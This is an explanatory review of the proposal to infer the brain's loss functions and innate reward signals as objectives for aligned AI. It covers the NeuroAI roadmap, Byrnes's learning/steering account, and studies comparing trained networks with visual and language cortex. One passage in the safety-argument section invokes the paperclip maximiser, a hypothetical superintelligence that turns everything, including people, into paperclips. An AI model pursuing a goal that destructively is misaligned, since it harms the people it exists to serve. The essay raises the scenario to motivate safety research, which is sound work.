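# Inferring the brain's loss functions and reward signals as targets for AI alignment

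## What does it mean to copy the brain's objectives into an AI?

Inferring the brain's loss functions is a proposed route to AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that people could safely live with. The neuroscientists and AI safety researchers who propose it want to work out what the brain learns to do well and what it finds good or bad from birth, then use the answer to help write the objectives of AI systems. They take humans as a model because people combine general intelligence with an ability to cooperate and to explore the world safely. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a research roadmap, covers the idea most fully. Nobody has yet recovered a complete set of objectives from any brain. So far there are a few methods, partial results from flies, birds, mice and people, and an argument for why the answer would matter.

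The proposal takes its vocabulary from machine learning, so a small artificial network is the easiest place to begin.

### The parts of a trained network

Suppose someone wants a program that estimates how sweet a fruit is from its redness and softness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The review *Deep learning for computational biology* describes a standard kind of neural network, which consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function (the most popular one turns negative sums into zero). In this example, two inputs feed two units in a middle layer, and those feed a single output unit. This arrangement is the network's *architecture*. The *training data* are measurements of redness, softness and sugar content for a few hundred fruits.

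One fruit might have redness 0.8, softness 0.5 and a measured sweetness of 0.9. If the middle units produce 0.5 and 0.1 with the starting weights, and the output unit multiplies each by 1 and adds them, the estimate is 0.6. The *loss function* (also called an objective function or cost function) measures how bad that estimate is. A common choice is the squared error, here (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09.

The *learning rule* is the procedure that changes the weights. In gradient descent, the usual rule, the computer calculates how fast the loss changes with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For the first output weight, the rate is −2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.3, so a step of one tenth that size raises the weight from 1 to 1.03. The same calculation raises the second output weight from 1 to 1.006. Those two changes alone raise the estimate to about 0.616 and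 reduce the loss to about 0.081. The computer adjusts the four earlier weights in the same way and goes on to the next fruit.

If we keep the fruits, the units and the learning rule the same but change the loss so that an overestimate counts ten times as heavily as an underestimate, the trained network will rate doubtful fruit as sour. This behavior is easy to explain from the loss but might take a long time to work out from the weights. The loss is a formula that doesn't refer to units or weights, so an engineer could also use it to train a network with a very different design. Here, copying an objective means using the same loss in a new system and letting that system learn its own weights. This is different from simulating a brain's wiring or training a machine to imitate what people do.

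### Reward, value and where rewards come from

When a thirsty mouse in a laboratory box presses a lever, it hears a click and, a moment later, receives a drop of water. The mouse learns from a *reward*, a signal of how good or bad its present situation is, rather than from a table of correct answers. The *reward function* is the rule that produces this signal. Here, it might give 1 for water while the mouse is thirsty and 0 for everything else. Researchers call learning from such a signal *reinforcement learning*.

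The *value* of a situation is the total future reward the animal expects from it. Models usually give later rewards less weight. If the water is worth 1 and each step of delay reduces the value by a tenth, the value is 0.9 at the click, one step before the water, and 0.81 at the lever press, two steps before. The click therefore has value even though the water hasn't arrived yet.

Water is a *primary reward*, or innate drive, because the genes specify that it feels good to a thirsty animal. After enough repetitions, the mouse may work for the click alone. The click has then become a *secondary reward*, which is rewarding only because of what the animal has learned. Money is the usual human example. Mineault and colleagues consider how the brain builds secondary rewards from primary ones an open question, though one possible explanation is that money gradually takes on the value of the food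 and other goods it buys.

They also insist that all rewards are ultimately internal. The experimenter controls the water, but the same drop is barely rewarding to a mouse that has just drunk its fill. Researchers therefore have to recover the rule the brain uses to determine reward, which includes thirst among its inputs, and a list of rewarding things in the world would not be enough.

Reward is a special kind of objective because the learner cannot calculate its slope. In the fruit example, the computer has a formula that connects every weight to the loss, but the mouse has no such formula for its synapses and the water, because the connection runs through a lever, a pump and an experimenter. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, conclude that an agent in this position must vary something and see what happens. The simplest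 method is to alter one connection, check whether the outcome improved, and keep or reverse the change. This is very slow in a large network, and altering all the connections at once hardly helps, because the effect of each change is hard to separate from the effects of the others. Reward-driven learners therefore have to explore, and what they learn depends partly on what they happen to try, so two agents with the same reward function can end up with different habits.

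### How the idea arose

The main starting point is a 2016 article by Marblestone and colleagues. By then, machine learning had made great progress by optimising simple objectives, while neuroscientists were cataloguing brain areas, cell types and molecules, and the two fields exchanged few ideas. Marblestone and colleagues tried to connect them with three hypotheses: that the brain optimises cost functions, that these functions differ between brain areas and change as the animal develops, and that the optimisation happens inside specialised structures laid down in advance by evolution.

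The article claims that the brain has mechanisms that determine how each neuron should change to improve an overall result, and other mechanisms, shaped by evolution, that set which results count. This is narrower than saying that the brain can be described as minimising a quantity. Physicists can describe a thrown stone that way too, and nobody thinks that the stone has an objective.

The article later became interesting for alignment because of its idea that the brain has *many* cost functions. The argument for this idea is that it may be much easier for a genome to specify a cost function with which the animal quickly learns a solution than to specify the solution itself. A duckling, for example, stores a template of its parent early on rather than hatching with one, and the template then supplies goals that help it learn other things, such as foraging. Human babies are drawn from birth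 to patterns with the rough layout of a face, and a circuit that responds to two dots above a line could pick out likely faces for a more capable region to learn from. A general-purpose learner that only tracked the statistics of its input might miss faces and hands, because they matter to a baby far more than their statistical prominence would suggest.

A crude detector can train a better one, as Marblestone and colleagues illustrate with a computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012). The model starts with a rule for spotting things that set other things in motion, which are often hands. The examples it finds train a second detector that recognises hands by their appearance, and the hand's position on the body provides a third source of evidence. Each cue helps improve the others, and the finished detector does better than any of the rules that trained it. Researchers were still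 studying whether infants learn this way, and Marblestone and colleagues acknowledge in their 2016 article that nobody had established which brain processes come from optimising a cost function and which from prewiring or other kinds of self-organisation.

Three years later, *A Deep Learning Framework for Neuroscience* (2019), by Blake Richards and many co-authors, applied this vocabulary to the study of the brain. Engineers do not decide what each unit in a deep network does. They choose an objective, a learning rule and an architecture, and the behaviour of the units follows from training. The paper argued that neuroscientists should explain brain circuits through the same three components. Mineault and colleagues add the environment and the task. They conclude that the objective is the natural component to copy into an AI, because it need not depend heavily on whether the hardware is neurons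 or chips, while architectures and learning rules may.

### The roadmap's three routes

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* reviews several ways neuroscience might make AI safer, from detailed brain simulation to better tools for inspecting networks. The paper treats inferring the brain's loss functions as part of "specification", the task of getting a system to do what its designers meant and not merely what they wrote down. It proposes three ways to infer them.

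One is to work backwards from artificial networks. Researchers train networks on a task that some part of the brain performs, such as recognising objects, and compare the activity inside them with recordings from animals or people. If networks trained on one objective match the recordings better than networks trained on another, that objective becomes a candidate for the brain's own. (The scores have so far been poor at telling objectives apart.)

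Another approach is to infer the reward function directly. Neuroscientists have long linked the activity of certain dopamine-releasing neurons to quantities in reinforcement learning, so researchers might be able to calculate backwards from that activity to the rewards behind it. They could also trace the inputs to those neurons, or infer rewards from an animal's choices, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning.

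The last route is to catalogue evolutionarily old drives and either build them into agents or simulate agents that have them. The roadmap cites a suggestion by Sarma and Hay that human values divide into values shared with other mammals, the contribution of human cognition, and the products of social and cultural evolution. Comparing the brains of different mammals might then isolate the shared values. The roadmap develops this route the least of the three.

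The routes lead to different kinds of things. Comparing networks with visual cortex might reveal what makes a good internal description of a scene, which could help make machine vision more robust, but a machine that saw exactly as people do could still care about nobody. Anyone who hopes to give an AI human motives is relying on the other two routes.

### The safety argument

The argument that this would make AI safer starts from the premise that designers have to give an agent some objective, and a very capable agent will pursue that objective even if it contains mistakes. Human motivation is an existing example of objectives that often produce cooperation. If researchers knew the human reward function in detail, they could discard the components behind aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy and put the useful ones into an AI.

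Mineault and colleagues illustrate this with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. They consider what would happen if the agent's rewards came from the human reward system. An agent with prosocial rewards would find mass suffering bad in itself, so it would rate the plan poorly from the start. An agent with a drive to explore safely would avoid drastic and irreversible changes even if it had misunderstood its instructions. If its drives were homeostatic, meaning that they weaken as the agent satisfies them, as thirst does, each batch of paperclips would bring less reward than the one before, until the reward for making more was too small to justify dismantling a city.

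All of this is plausible, and the roadmap claims only that catastrophe becomes less likely. But its own account of human physiology complicates the point about satiable drives. Thirst switches off, while the reward for food never saturates completely, apparently because the body can store the surplus as fat. The roadmap also reports a speculation that the brain handles money through the same unsaturating pathways. An AI with faithfully human rewards might therefore be hardest to satisfy in the areas where accumulating more gives it more power. A designer could install only the drives that switch off, but that would mean editing the human reward function. It would also assume that the parts can be separated cleanly, and the roadmap describes primary rewards as interacting in complex ways.

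### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has given the proposal an anatomy. He divides the brain in two. The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and in his view it starts life with nothing useful in it and acquires its content from experience. Mineault and colleagues report his rough estimate that it makes up 96% of the brain. The *steering subsystem*, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate, and it supplies the rewards and other signals that train the rest. This would explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive one another socially, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure. (How fixed circuits could reward anything as abstract as friendship is a puzzle, which Byrnes tries to solve with learned predictors that he calls thought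 assessors.)

*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* announces revisions to a series Byrnes first published in early 2022. In the announcement, he expects that anyone who builds a brain-like AGI, a general AI that learns by methods similar to the brain's, will find a "reward function slot" in the source code and will have to put something there. With the wrong contents, the system will be indifferent to whether people live or die, and nobody knows the right contents. Byrnes holds that all human desires, including compassion and the desire for justice, trace back directly or indirectly to innate rewards. One of his reasons is that if a programmer permanently set the reward of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by reinforcement, to zero, it would keep producing random moves forever and would never start to pursue justice.

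That example shows that a reinforcement learner needs a reward from somewhere, but it doesn't settle whether the human cortex begins empty, which experts dispute. Byrnes himself says that neuroscientists in the connectionist tradition, such as Randall O'Reilly, would mostly agree with him, while Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and most other evolutionary psychologists would reject the idea. The dispute matters to the whole project because, if evolution also built concepts and dispositions into the cortex, copying the rewards alone would leave out part of what makes motives distinctively human.

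Adam Marblestone, first author of the 2016 article, has become the best-known advocate of Byrnes's picture. In an essay in the magazine Asterisk, he divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that researchers have substantially mastered the first two but barely explored the third. He made the same case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. In his view, machine learning favours mathematically simple losses, such as the error in predicting the next piece of a text. Evolution may have produced many specific losses, which act on different brain areas and switch on at different ages. This could help to explain how people learn so much from so little data, though he calls the idea a personal hunch. His contrast is strongest for the first stage of training language models, because developers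 follow text prediction with other stages in which people or programs grade whole answers.

Marblestone cites indirect evidence from a 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had encoded elaborate, species-specific instructions in those regions and left the cortex as a fairly uniform learning system. The finding is suggestive, but those regions also run the body's basic functions, which could explain why they have so many cell types.

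The standing objection is Rich Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson", that general methods with enough computing power keep beating hand-crafted detail, including detail inspired by the brain. The objection has held up well as a prediction of what makes AI capable. It has less force against the alignment proposal, which uses the evolved signals to determine a system's goals, however capable the system is. Marblestone concedes that the relevance of Byrnes's theory depends on how AI develops. He writes that the theory has little to offer AI safety if large language models turn out not to need a brain-like design.

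### Recovery, transfer and choice of target

Three separate things have to go right for the proposal to work, and success at one of them is no guarantee of the others.

Researchers would first have to infer the brain's objectives. When a mouse presses a lever that clicks and delivers water, an observer cannot tell just by watching whether it is pressing for the water, the click or the feel of the lever. Turning off the water would help distinguish these explanations, but comparable experiments on shame or loyalty in people are much harder to devise. The question of whether the available data could single out one objective among the candidates is called *identifiability*.

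The recovered objectives would also have to produce human-like values in a machine. A person's values come from innate rewards as well as a body, a childhood and a culture. Mineault and colleagues note that even identical twins can have very different lives, and an AI with human rewards would differ from any human far more than identical twins differ from each other.

The copied values would also have to be worth having. The roadmap acknowledges that humans wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, and that great intelligence has never guaranteed good conduct. It therefore proposes copying values selectively. It adds that the right values for an AI may not be human values at all, because two parties that compete for the same niche tend to end up in conflict, or with one dominating the other. It favours complementary roles for humans and AI systems.

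## What do trained networks reveal about the objectives of cortex?

A *task-driven network* is one that neuroscientists train on a task and then compare with brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues list applications in hearing, movement, smell and navigation, but the method began with the *ventral visual stream*, the chain of areas that primates use to recognise objects. Signals pass from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). V1 neurons respond mostly to edges, while the activity of IT neurons is enough to identify the object in view, even after it has moved or turned.

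### How the comparison works

Suppose some scientists think the ventral stream learns to name objects, and others think it learns to treat two views of the same scene as alike. A researcher can train one network on each objective, using the same architecture and pictures, and freeze the weights. She then shows a few thousand new pictures to both networks and to a monkey with electrodes in its inferior temporal (IT) cortex, and stores the activity of every network unit and recorded neuron.

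No unit in either network corresponds to a particular neuron, so the researcher needs a way to translate between units and neurons. The usual choice is a *linear map*, which predicts a neuron's response as a weighted sum of the activity of many units. If the weights for a neuron are 3 for one unit and 4 for another, and a picture of a chair drives those units to 2 and 1, the predicted response is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 spikes per second. A regression fits the weights on most of the pictures, often 90%, and the researcher then uses those weights to predict the responses to the rest. The test needs new pictures because a map with a thousand weights can fit the responses to the old ones without capturing anything real about the neuron. The accuracy on the new pictures is the network's *linear predictivity*.

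Neurons also respond a little differently each time the same picture appears, and no model could predict that variation. Researchers estimate it by showing each picture several times. If 60% of the variance in a neuron's responses is repeatable, a perfect model would explain 60%, so a model that explains 30% gets a noise-corrected score of 50%. The score for a brain area is usually the median or average over its neurons.

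These scores are hard to compare across studies. Some studies report the correlation between predicted and actual responses, and others report its square, the share of variance explained. For example, *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports a noise-corrected correlation of 0.88 for IT, or about 77% of the variance. Studies also use different pictures and recordings, so a ranking of networks within one study is more informative than a raw score.

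### Object recognition as a candidate

The best-known early result is in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, by Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014). They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at 5,760 images of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. Each image appeared for a tenth of a second. The objects varied in position, size and angle and stood in front of unrelated backgrounds, which made them hard for computer vision systems of the time to recognize.

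The researchers first generated thousands of small convolutional networks, which apply the same operations at every point of an image. The networks had random filters and differed only in design settings, such as the number of layers. About 2,000 of the designs were random draws, about 2,000 came from a search for designs that categorised objects well, and about 1,900 came from a search for designs that predicted the IT recordings. Networks that categorised objects better also tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among the random designs and 0.78 among those from the search for good categorisers, even though that search used no neural data. The best categorisers predicted IT as well as the designs selected for predicting it.

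They then built a larger four-layer network and optimised it on images of entirely different kinds of object. It matched human accuracy on the original categories. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best older model. The layer below explained 51.7% in V4, against 34.1% for the best older model. The V4 result is the more striking of the two, because that layer had no objective of its own and its features came from optimising the layer above to recognise objects.

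To check whether knowing the categories is enough to predict IT, Yamins and colleagues tested a hypothetical observer that knew every image's category and nothing else. It predicted IT less well than the network did and explained almost none of the variance in V4. They concluded that neither the task nor the layered architecture is sufficient alone, and that the two produce the match together.

The study supports the view that networks trained to recognize objects match cortex better than networks that do nothing useful, and better than several hand-built models of vision. But it mainly compared networks that did this one task well with networks that did it badly, so it left open whether training on a quite different task would have matched cortex equally well.

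### Rival objectives that fit equally well

Naming objects is an unlikely training objective for a biological visual system, because babies and monkeys don't get a million labelled pictures. *Self-supervised* objectives avoid this problem by deriving the training signal from the images themselves. Contrastive training, one self-supervised method, starts with two altered copies of each picture, made for example by cropping it in different places. The network is then adjusted so that its activity is similar for copies of the same picture and different for copies of different pictures.

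In *Unsupervised Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream*, Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained without labels predicted neural responses in several ventral areas at least as well as the best supervised networks. The networks still developed brain-like representations when trained on noisy video from cameras on children's heads. Adding a small number of labels made their pattern of mistakes more like that of humans.

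This made the whole approach more biologically plausible, since a child could learn from such an objective. It also meant that the recordings no longer gave a reason to prefer object naming, because two quite differently formulated objectives fit them equally well.

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 224 models, chosen to vary one property at a time. Many of the models predicted brain responses about equally well, although their internal representations clearly differed. Mineault and colleagues cite this study as evidence that finer distinctions between loss functions are hard to infer from brain data.

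Conwell and colleagues suspect that the standard ways of linking models to brains are too flexible. A linear map can pick out the features that help to predict a neuron and give the others a weight near zero. Two networks can then get the same score as long as both contain the useful features somewhere, whatever else they contain. (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose a stricter comparison for this reason.)

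Conwell, McMahon and colleagues report in *Monkey See, Model Knew* that large language models accurately predict how visual cortex responds to images, in monkeys as well as in people. Monkeys have no language, so their visual cortex did not learn the task those models were trained on.

### Six flat years on Brain-Score

Better networks might have broken the tie. Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks models by their similarity to brain and behavioural data, was meant to encourage their development. Mineault and colleagues plotted Brain-Score results on nine visual datasets against the order in which models arrived, and found that scores had stayed roughly flat for about six years. By contrast, AI systems usually master a machine-learning benchmark within a few years.

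One of the roadmap's three explanations is that the models are too similar. Engineers designed most of them for practical purposes, and the models may all converge on much the same representations, so comparing them wouldn't show which change would bring a model closer to the brain. Another is that the scores don't distinguish well between models that really are different, as the work of Conwell and colleagues suggests.

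The roadmap's remaining explanation is noise, meaning that seemingly harmless changes to the evaluation can reorder the ranking. This problem is worst when the linear map has far more weights than there are pictures. Many sets of weights then fit the training pictures equally well, and the score depends partly on how many independent dimensions the network's activity has. The choice of measure also matters. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* notes that Brain-Scores rise with image-classification accuracy before levelling off, whereas another study found that more complex models were less like the human brain. That study used representational similarity analysis, which checks whether the same pairs of images produce similar activity in both systems.

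The explanations can all be true, and they imply different repairs. If the models are too alike, researchers need models that differ more from current ones. If the scores are flawed, they might not reflect an improvement even if such models were better. Lindsey and Issa (2024) took the weakening link between classification and neural fit as a reason to look for principles beyond classification.

### Does scale help?

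Larger models and more data have improved almost everything else in AI, so they might also improve the match to the brain. Gokce and Schrimpf tested this in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) by training more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. They scored each network on how closely it matched recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on how closely its confusions between objects resembled those of primates.

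Gokce and Schrimpf found that the neural score levelled off as training computation increased. Their best-fitting curve is S = 0.48 − 0.55C^(−0.16), where S is the score and C is the training computation in units of 10¹³ operations. On this curve, the score rises from about 0.35 at 10¹⁷ operations to 0.42 at 10¹⁹ and 0.45 at 10²¹, and never exceeds 0.48. The behavioural curve, S = 1 − 1.4C^(−0.06), gives about 0.19, 0.39 and 0.54 for the same three amounts and approaches a perfect score of 1. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

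A network can make increasingly primate-like mistakes while its internal activity gets no closer to the brain's. Someone who inferred the brain's objective from behaviour alone would therefore see steady progress where neural recordings show almost none.

The study also tests rival objectives more cleanly than a survey of ready-made models can, because the researchers trained the networks themselves. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet50) and a transformer (ViT-S) on the same images, using either object labels or one of two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and DINO. The transformer needed many more training steps to reach a given brain-similarity score with labels than with the self-supervised objectives. All the combinations eventually approached the same ceiling, so the objective affected how quickly a network became brain-like but had little effect on its final similarity to the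 brain.

The training images made more difference. Networks trained on photographs of places scored below the trend for those trained on broad collections of objects, and training on handwritten digits hardly raised the score. Architecture mattered most at the start, since convolutional networks scored well before any training. It is therefore risky to credit an objective with a good score unless researchers held the images and architecture constant.

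In a talk in September 2025, Schrimpf, who led the creation of Brain-Score, said bluntly that AI-style scaling would not solve brain modelling. He thought more brain data was promising. Brain-Score had over 100 benchmarks by then.

### As good as another brain

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared many vision models with fMRI recordings, which track people's brain activity through blood oxygen. The V-JEPA 2 models, which learn from video without labels, scored highest overall, but very different models got comparable scores. The paper also measured how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. On linear predictivity, the best models matched or beat this brain-to-brain score in almost every visual region.

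This result can be consistent with a score stuck below one half, because the two studies use different data and standards. Gokce and Schrimpf compare a model with a perfect prediction of all the repeatable activity in an animal's neurons. In the 2026 comparison, a model only has to predict a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain would. Because no two brains match perfectly, a model could meet that standard and still leave much of the activity unexplained. Both findings are discouraging for choosing between objectives, because the leading models in each study have similar scores near a limit.

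*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) offers a possible explanation for why such different networks end up similar. The study examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions (separate patterns of variation in activity) from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. Some dimensions appeared in nearly all the networks, and others in only one. The shared dimensions best matched human fMRI recordings. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its measured similarity to the brain.

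If this is right, networks fit visual cortex largely because of features that almost any capable visual system learns from natural images. One would expect an objective to show its influence in the dimensions peculiar to individual networks, but these contribute little to the score. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* is consistent with this. It reports that a model's architecture, objective, training data, size and accuracy do not determine how universal its representations are.

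A few results still favour particular changes to the objective. In *Contrastive-Equivariant self-supervised learning improves alignment with primate visual area IT*, Yerxa, Feather and colleagues (2025) modified a contrastive objective so that the network keeps information about how two copies of a picture differ, instead of discarding it, and the fit to IT improved. Adversarial training, in which the network must give the right answer on images altered slightly to fool it, also helps. But when Gokce and Schrimpf applied it to their networks, the scores rose but stayed on the existing curve.

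### Does the brain learn language by predicting words?

In language studies, the recordings usually come from people listening to stories in an fMRI scanner, and a linear map predicts the activity of each small block of brain tissue from a language model's activity. Models that predict the next word better also tend to predict brain activity better. Some researchers took this as evidence for *predictive coding*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors.

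Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, replicated the finding that representations that better predict the next word also better predict brain activity. They also showed that this is weak evidence that cortex is optimized for prediction. They took 97 representations of the same words from language models, grammar taggers, translation systems and other sources, and measured how well each predicted the brain activity of five people who each listened to about five hours of podcasts. A representation's performance on this measure correlated at 0.847 with how well it predicted the next word, and at 0.864 with how well it could be used to reconstruct the other representations, a measure of its general usefulness.

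They then tried a deliberately absurd alternative. They measured how well each representation predicted the internal features of a network that translates English into German, and this also correlated with the fit to the brain, at 0.780. By the reasoning that supports predictive coding, one could conclude that the listeners' brains were trained to translate into German, a language none of them spoke fluently. (Mineault and colleagues reverse the direction of translation and describe the two objectives as equally good at predicting the brain. The correlations are close but not equal, and Antonello and Huth did not train a matched pair of networks on the two tasks.)

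A comparison of layers within GPT-2 Small, an early language model, makes the prediction account look weaker still. The last of its twelve layers predicts the next word best, but the ninth predicted brain activity best. Adding the last layer to the ninth explained no significant further variance anywhere in the cortex. If the brain represented predictions of the next word, one would expect the last layer to help somewhere.

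Antonello and Huth think language models fit the brain because predicting words happens to be a good way to discover generally useful features of language. They do not treat their results as evidence against predictive coding, because the brain might predict ideas instead of exact words, and fMRI might be too slow and coarse to detect the relevant signals. They ask defenders of the theory to specify what observation would count against it.

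Some researchers had reported seemingly more direct evidence. Representations of a word could predict brain activity from before the listener heard it, as if the brain had already anticipated "name" on hearing "what's in a". *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) describes a reanalysis by Inés Schönmann and colleagues that undermines this argument. Neighbouring words depend on each other, so activity that represents only the present word will carry some information about the next one. To show this, Schönmann and colleagues replaced the brain in the analysis with two systems that cannot predict anything: a fixed set of word vectors and a description of the sound. Both appeared to anticipate upcoming words in the same way, and a standard statistical correction did not remove the effect.

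Predicting these recordings may not require a language model's full representation. *Open reviews* (2026) discusses a study by Singh, Antonello and colleagues, who had an AI answer 35 plain-language questions about each moment of a story. The answers predicted fMRI activity about as well as the much larger representations inside a language model. This suggests that much of a language model's accuracy in predicting brain activity comes from representing the content of the stories, which a network could learn to do under many objectives. Word prediction remains a reasonable hypothesis about the brain, but the success of language models as brain models doesn't particularly support it.

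### Which objectives are out, and which are tied

The method is best at rejecting candidates that lead to poor features. Raw pixels, older hand-built models and a bare list of object categories match IT and V4 less well than networks trained on a demanding task with varied natural images. Networks trained on narrow tasks also match poorly. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on many different visual tasks and found that those trained on semantic tasks, which concern what things are, tended to match V4 best. In networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points, the same layer matched both V1 and V4, as in an untrained network, so these networks did not reproduce the order of the two areas.

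In the 2026 fMRI comparison, the Taskonomy networks, each trained on one specific visual task, scored lowest. Their training images all showed indoor scenes, which may explain the low scores as much as their objectives do.

The method has also distinguished between two more substantial candidate objectives for the dorsal stream, the visual pathway that handles motion and position. *STSBench* recounts an earlier study in which Mineault and others compared a network trained to recognise actions with one trained to estimate the viewer's own movement, and concluded that the pathway is optimised for estimating self-motion. The method was meant to give this kind of answer, and it did so here by comparing objectives that need quite different information from the same scene.

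V1 is a reason not to assume that trained networks will reveal an objective for every area of cortex. According to *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026), hand-made filters tuned to the direction and spacing of edges still predict V1 responses substantially better than learned networks. Supervised training improves the fit only modestly over random weights, although adversarial training improves it more. A network's good fit to V1 is therefore weak evidence that the brain shares the network's objective.

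Tests have not yet distinguished object naming from the main self-supervised objectives as the objective of the higher ventral stream. In language, they have not distinguished next-word prediction from a loosely defined group of objectives that would produce similarly general features. A low score is evidence only against an objective combined with a particular architecture and set of images, not against the objective in general. Most of the tests also train a network on a single objective, whereas Marblestone and colleagues proposed in 2016 that the brain has many. An objective that fits poorly alone could still be one of several that shape an area.

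The ties matter to someone who wants to know what the brain is optimising, but may not matter to an engineer who only wants brain-like visual features, because the tied objectives produce much the same features. Better recordings or a stricter measure may not break the ties. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that convergence is probably inevitable for tasks that are hard enough, because those tasks have few compact solutions.

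## Can different objectives leave the same trace in the brain?

If hard tasks have few compact solutions, as Yamins and Nayebi argue, then someone who knows a network's task can predict roughly what its internal activity will look like. Anyone trying to recover the brain's objectives has to reason the other way, from activity to task. That inference can fail even when the first is sound, because different tasks can produce similar activity. Similarly, every road map of Paris shows the Seine, but so do maps for boaters and geologists, so you can't tell what a map is for from the fact that it shows the river.

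Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, describe how each kind of reasoning can go wrong. Many loss functions can share a solution, so a researcher who finds a matching network may accept the wrong objective. One loss function can also have many solutions, so she may train a network on exactly the right objective, get activity unlike the brain's, and reject it. (Inferring rewards from an animal's choices runs into a similar ambiguity.)

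### The same outputs from different hidden responses

A two-layer network without thresholds is enough to show the problem. Suppose two numbers describe each picture, and the first layer passes them unchanged to two hidden units. The output unit adds the first hidden response to four times the second. If pictures A, B and C are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), the outputs are 1, 4 and 6.

The output is W₂W₁x, where x is the picture and W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers. If we insert a matrix Q and its inverse Q⁻¹ between the layers, they cancel, so W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x equals W₂W₁x for every picture. Merging Q into the first layer and Q⁻¹ into the second gives an ordinary two-layer network with different weights. For example, if Q multiplies the second hidden response by 4, Q⁻¹ divides it by 4, so the output weights change from (1, 4) to (1, 1).

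| Picture | Hidden responses before | Hidden responses after | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 4) | 4 |
| C | (2, 1) | (2, 4) | 6 |

A common measure of similarity between two hidden responses is their dot product, which is found by multiplying them unit by unit and adding the results. In the original network, C has a similarity of 2 with A and 1 with B. In the altered network, its similarity with A is still 2, but its similarity with B is 4 × 4 = 16. C now resembles B more than A, although the network's outputs are the same. Representational similarity analysis would detect this change. Fitting a linear map between the two networks' hidden responses would not, because the map could multiply the second unit by 4. Any other matrix with an inverse, including one that mixes the two units, would also preserve the outputs.

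The reverse problem, where networks with the same hidden activity compute different things, matters more for finding objectives. If we keep the altered network's hidden responses and change its output weights from (1, 1) to (1, −1), the outputs become 1, −4 and −2, but a recording from its hidden layer would be identical.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every set of weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible error. They found that if nothing else constrains the weights, the similarities between the network's hidden responses to different items can be almost anything. In one demonstration, a network sorted items into a hierarchy while its hidden responses to them, drawn as points, formed the shape of an elephant. They also trained a nonlinear network, with thresholds, to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its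 hidden responses to 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer to any training image.

This freedom also affects the standard scores. When Braun and colleagues used a linear map to predict one network's hidden responses from another's, the accuracy depended mainly on how tightly each network's weights were constrained, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

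### What economy and positive firing rates restore

Only one pattern of hidden similarities is possible if the network keeps the total size of its hidden responses and output weights as small as possible. In the example, this network places all three hidden responses along a single line, in the same proportions as the outputs, 1 : 4 : 6. Braun and colleagues show that random noise in the weights favours such solutions, because they lose the least accuracy. Neither noise in the inputs nor the need to generalise to new data favours them. Real synapses fluctuate, so brains may well be pushed towards such solutions too.

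In this favourable case, squaring the matrix of hidden similarities gives the similarities between the outputs. But a network that had learned to produce −1, −4 and −6 would have the same hidden similarities. Because the network fits its targets perfectly, the squared error and the absolute error are both zero at the same weights, so one could not tell from the recordings which error it was trained to minimise.

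Neurons also cannot fire at negative rates, a constraint these linear networks lack. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) study representations that carry the information a task needs with as little firing and synaptic weight as possible. For a large family of such problems, they prove that the search for the best similarities is convex, so any locally best answer is also best overall, though different answers may tie for best. They present this partly as a reply to Braun and colleagues, and conclude that the brain's choice of similarities is far from arbitrary.

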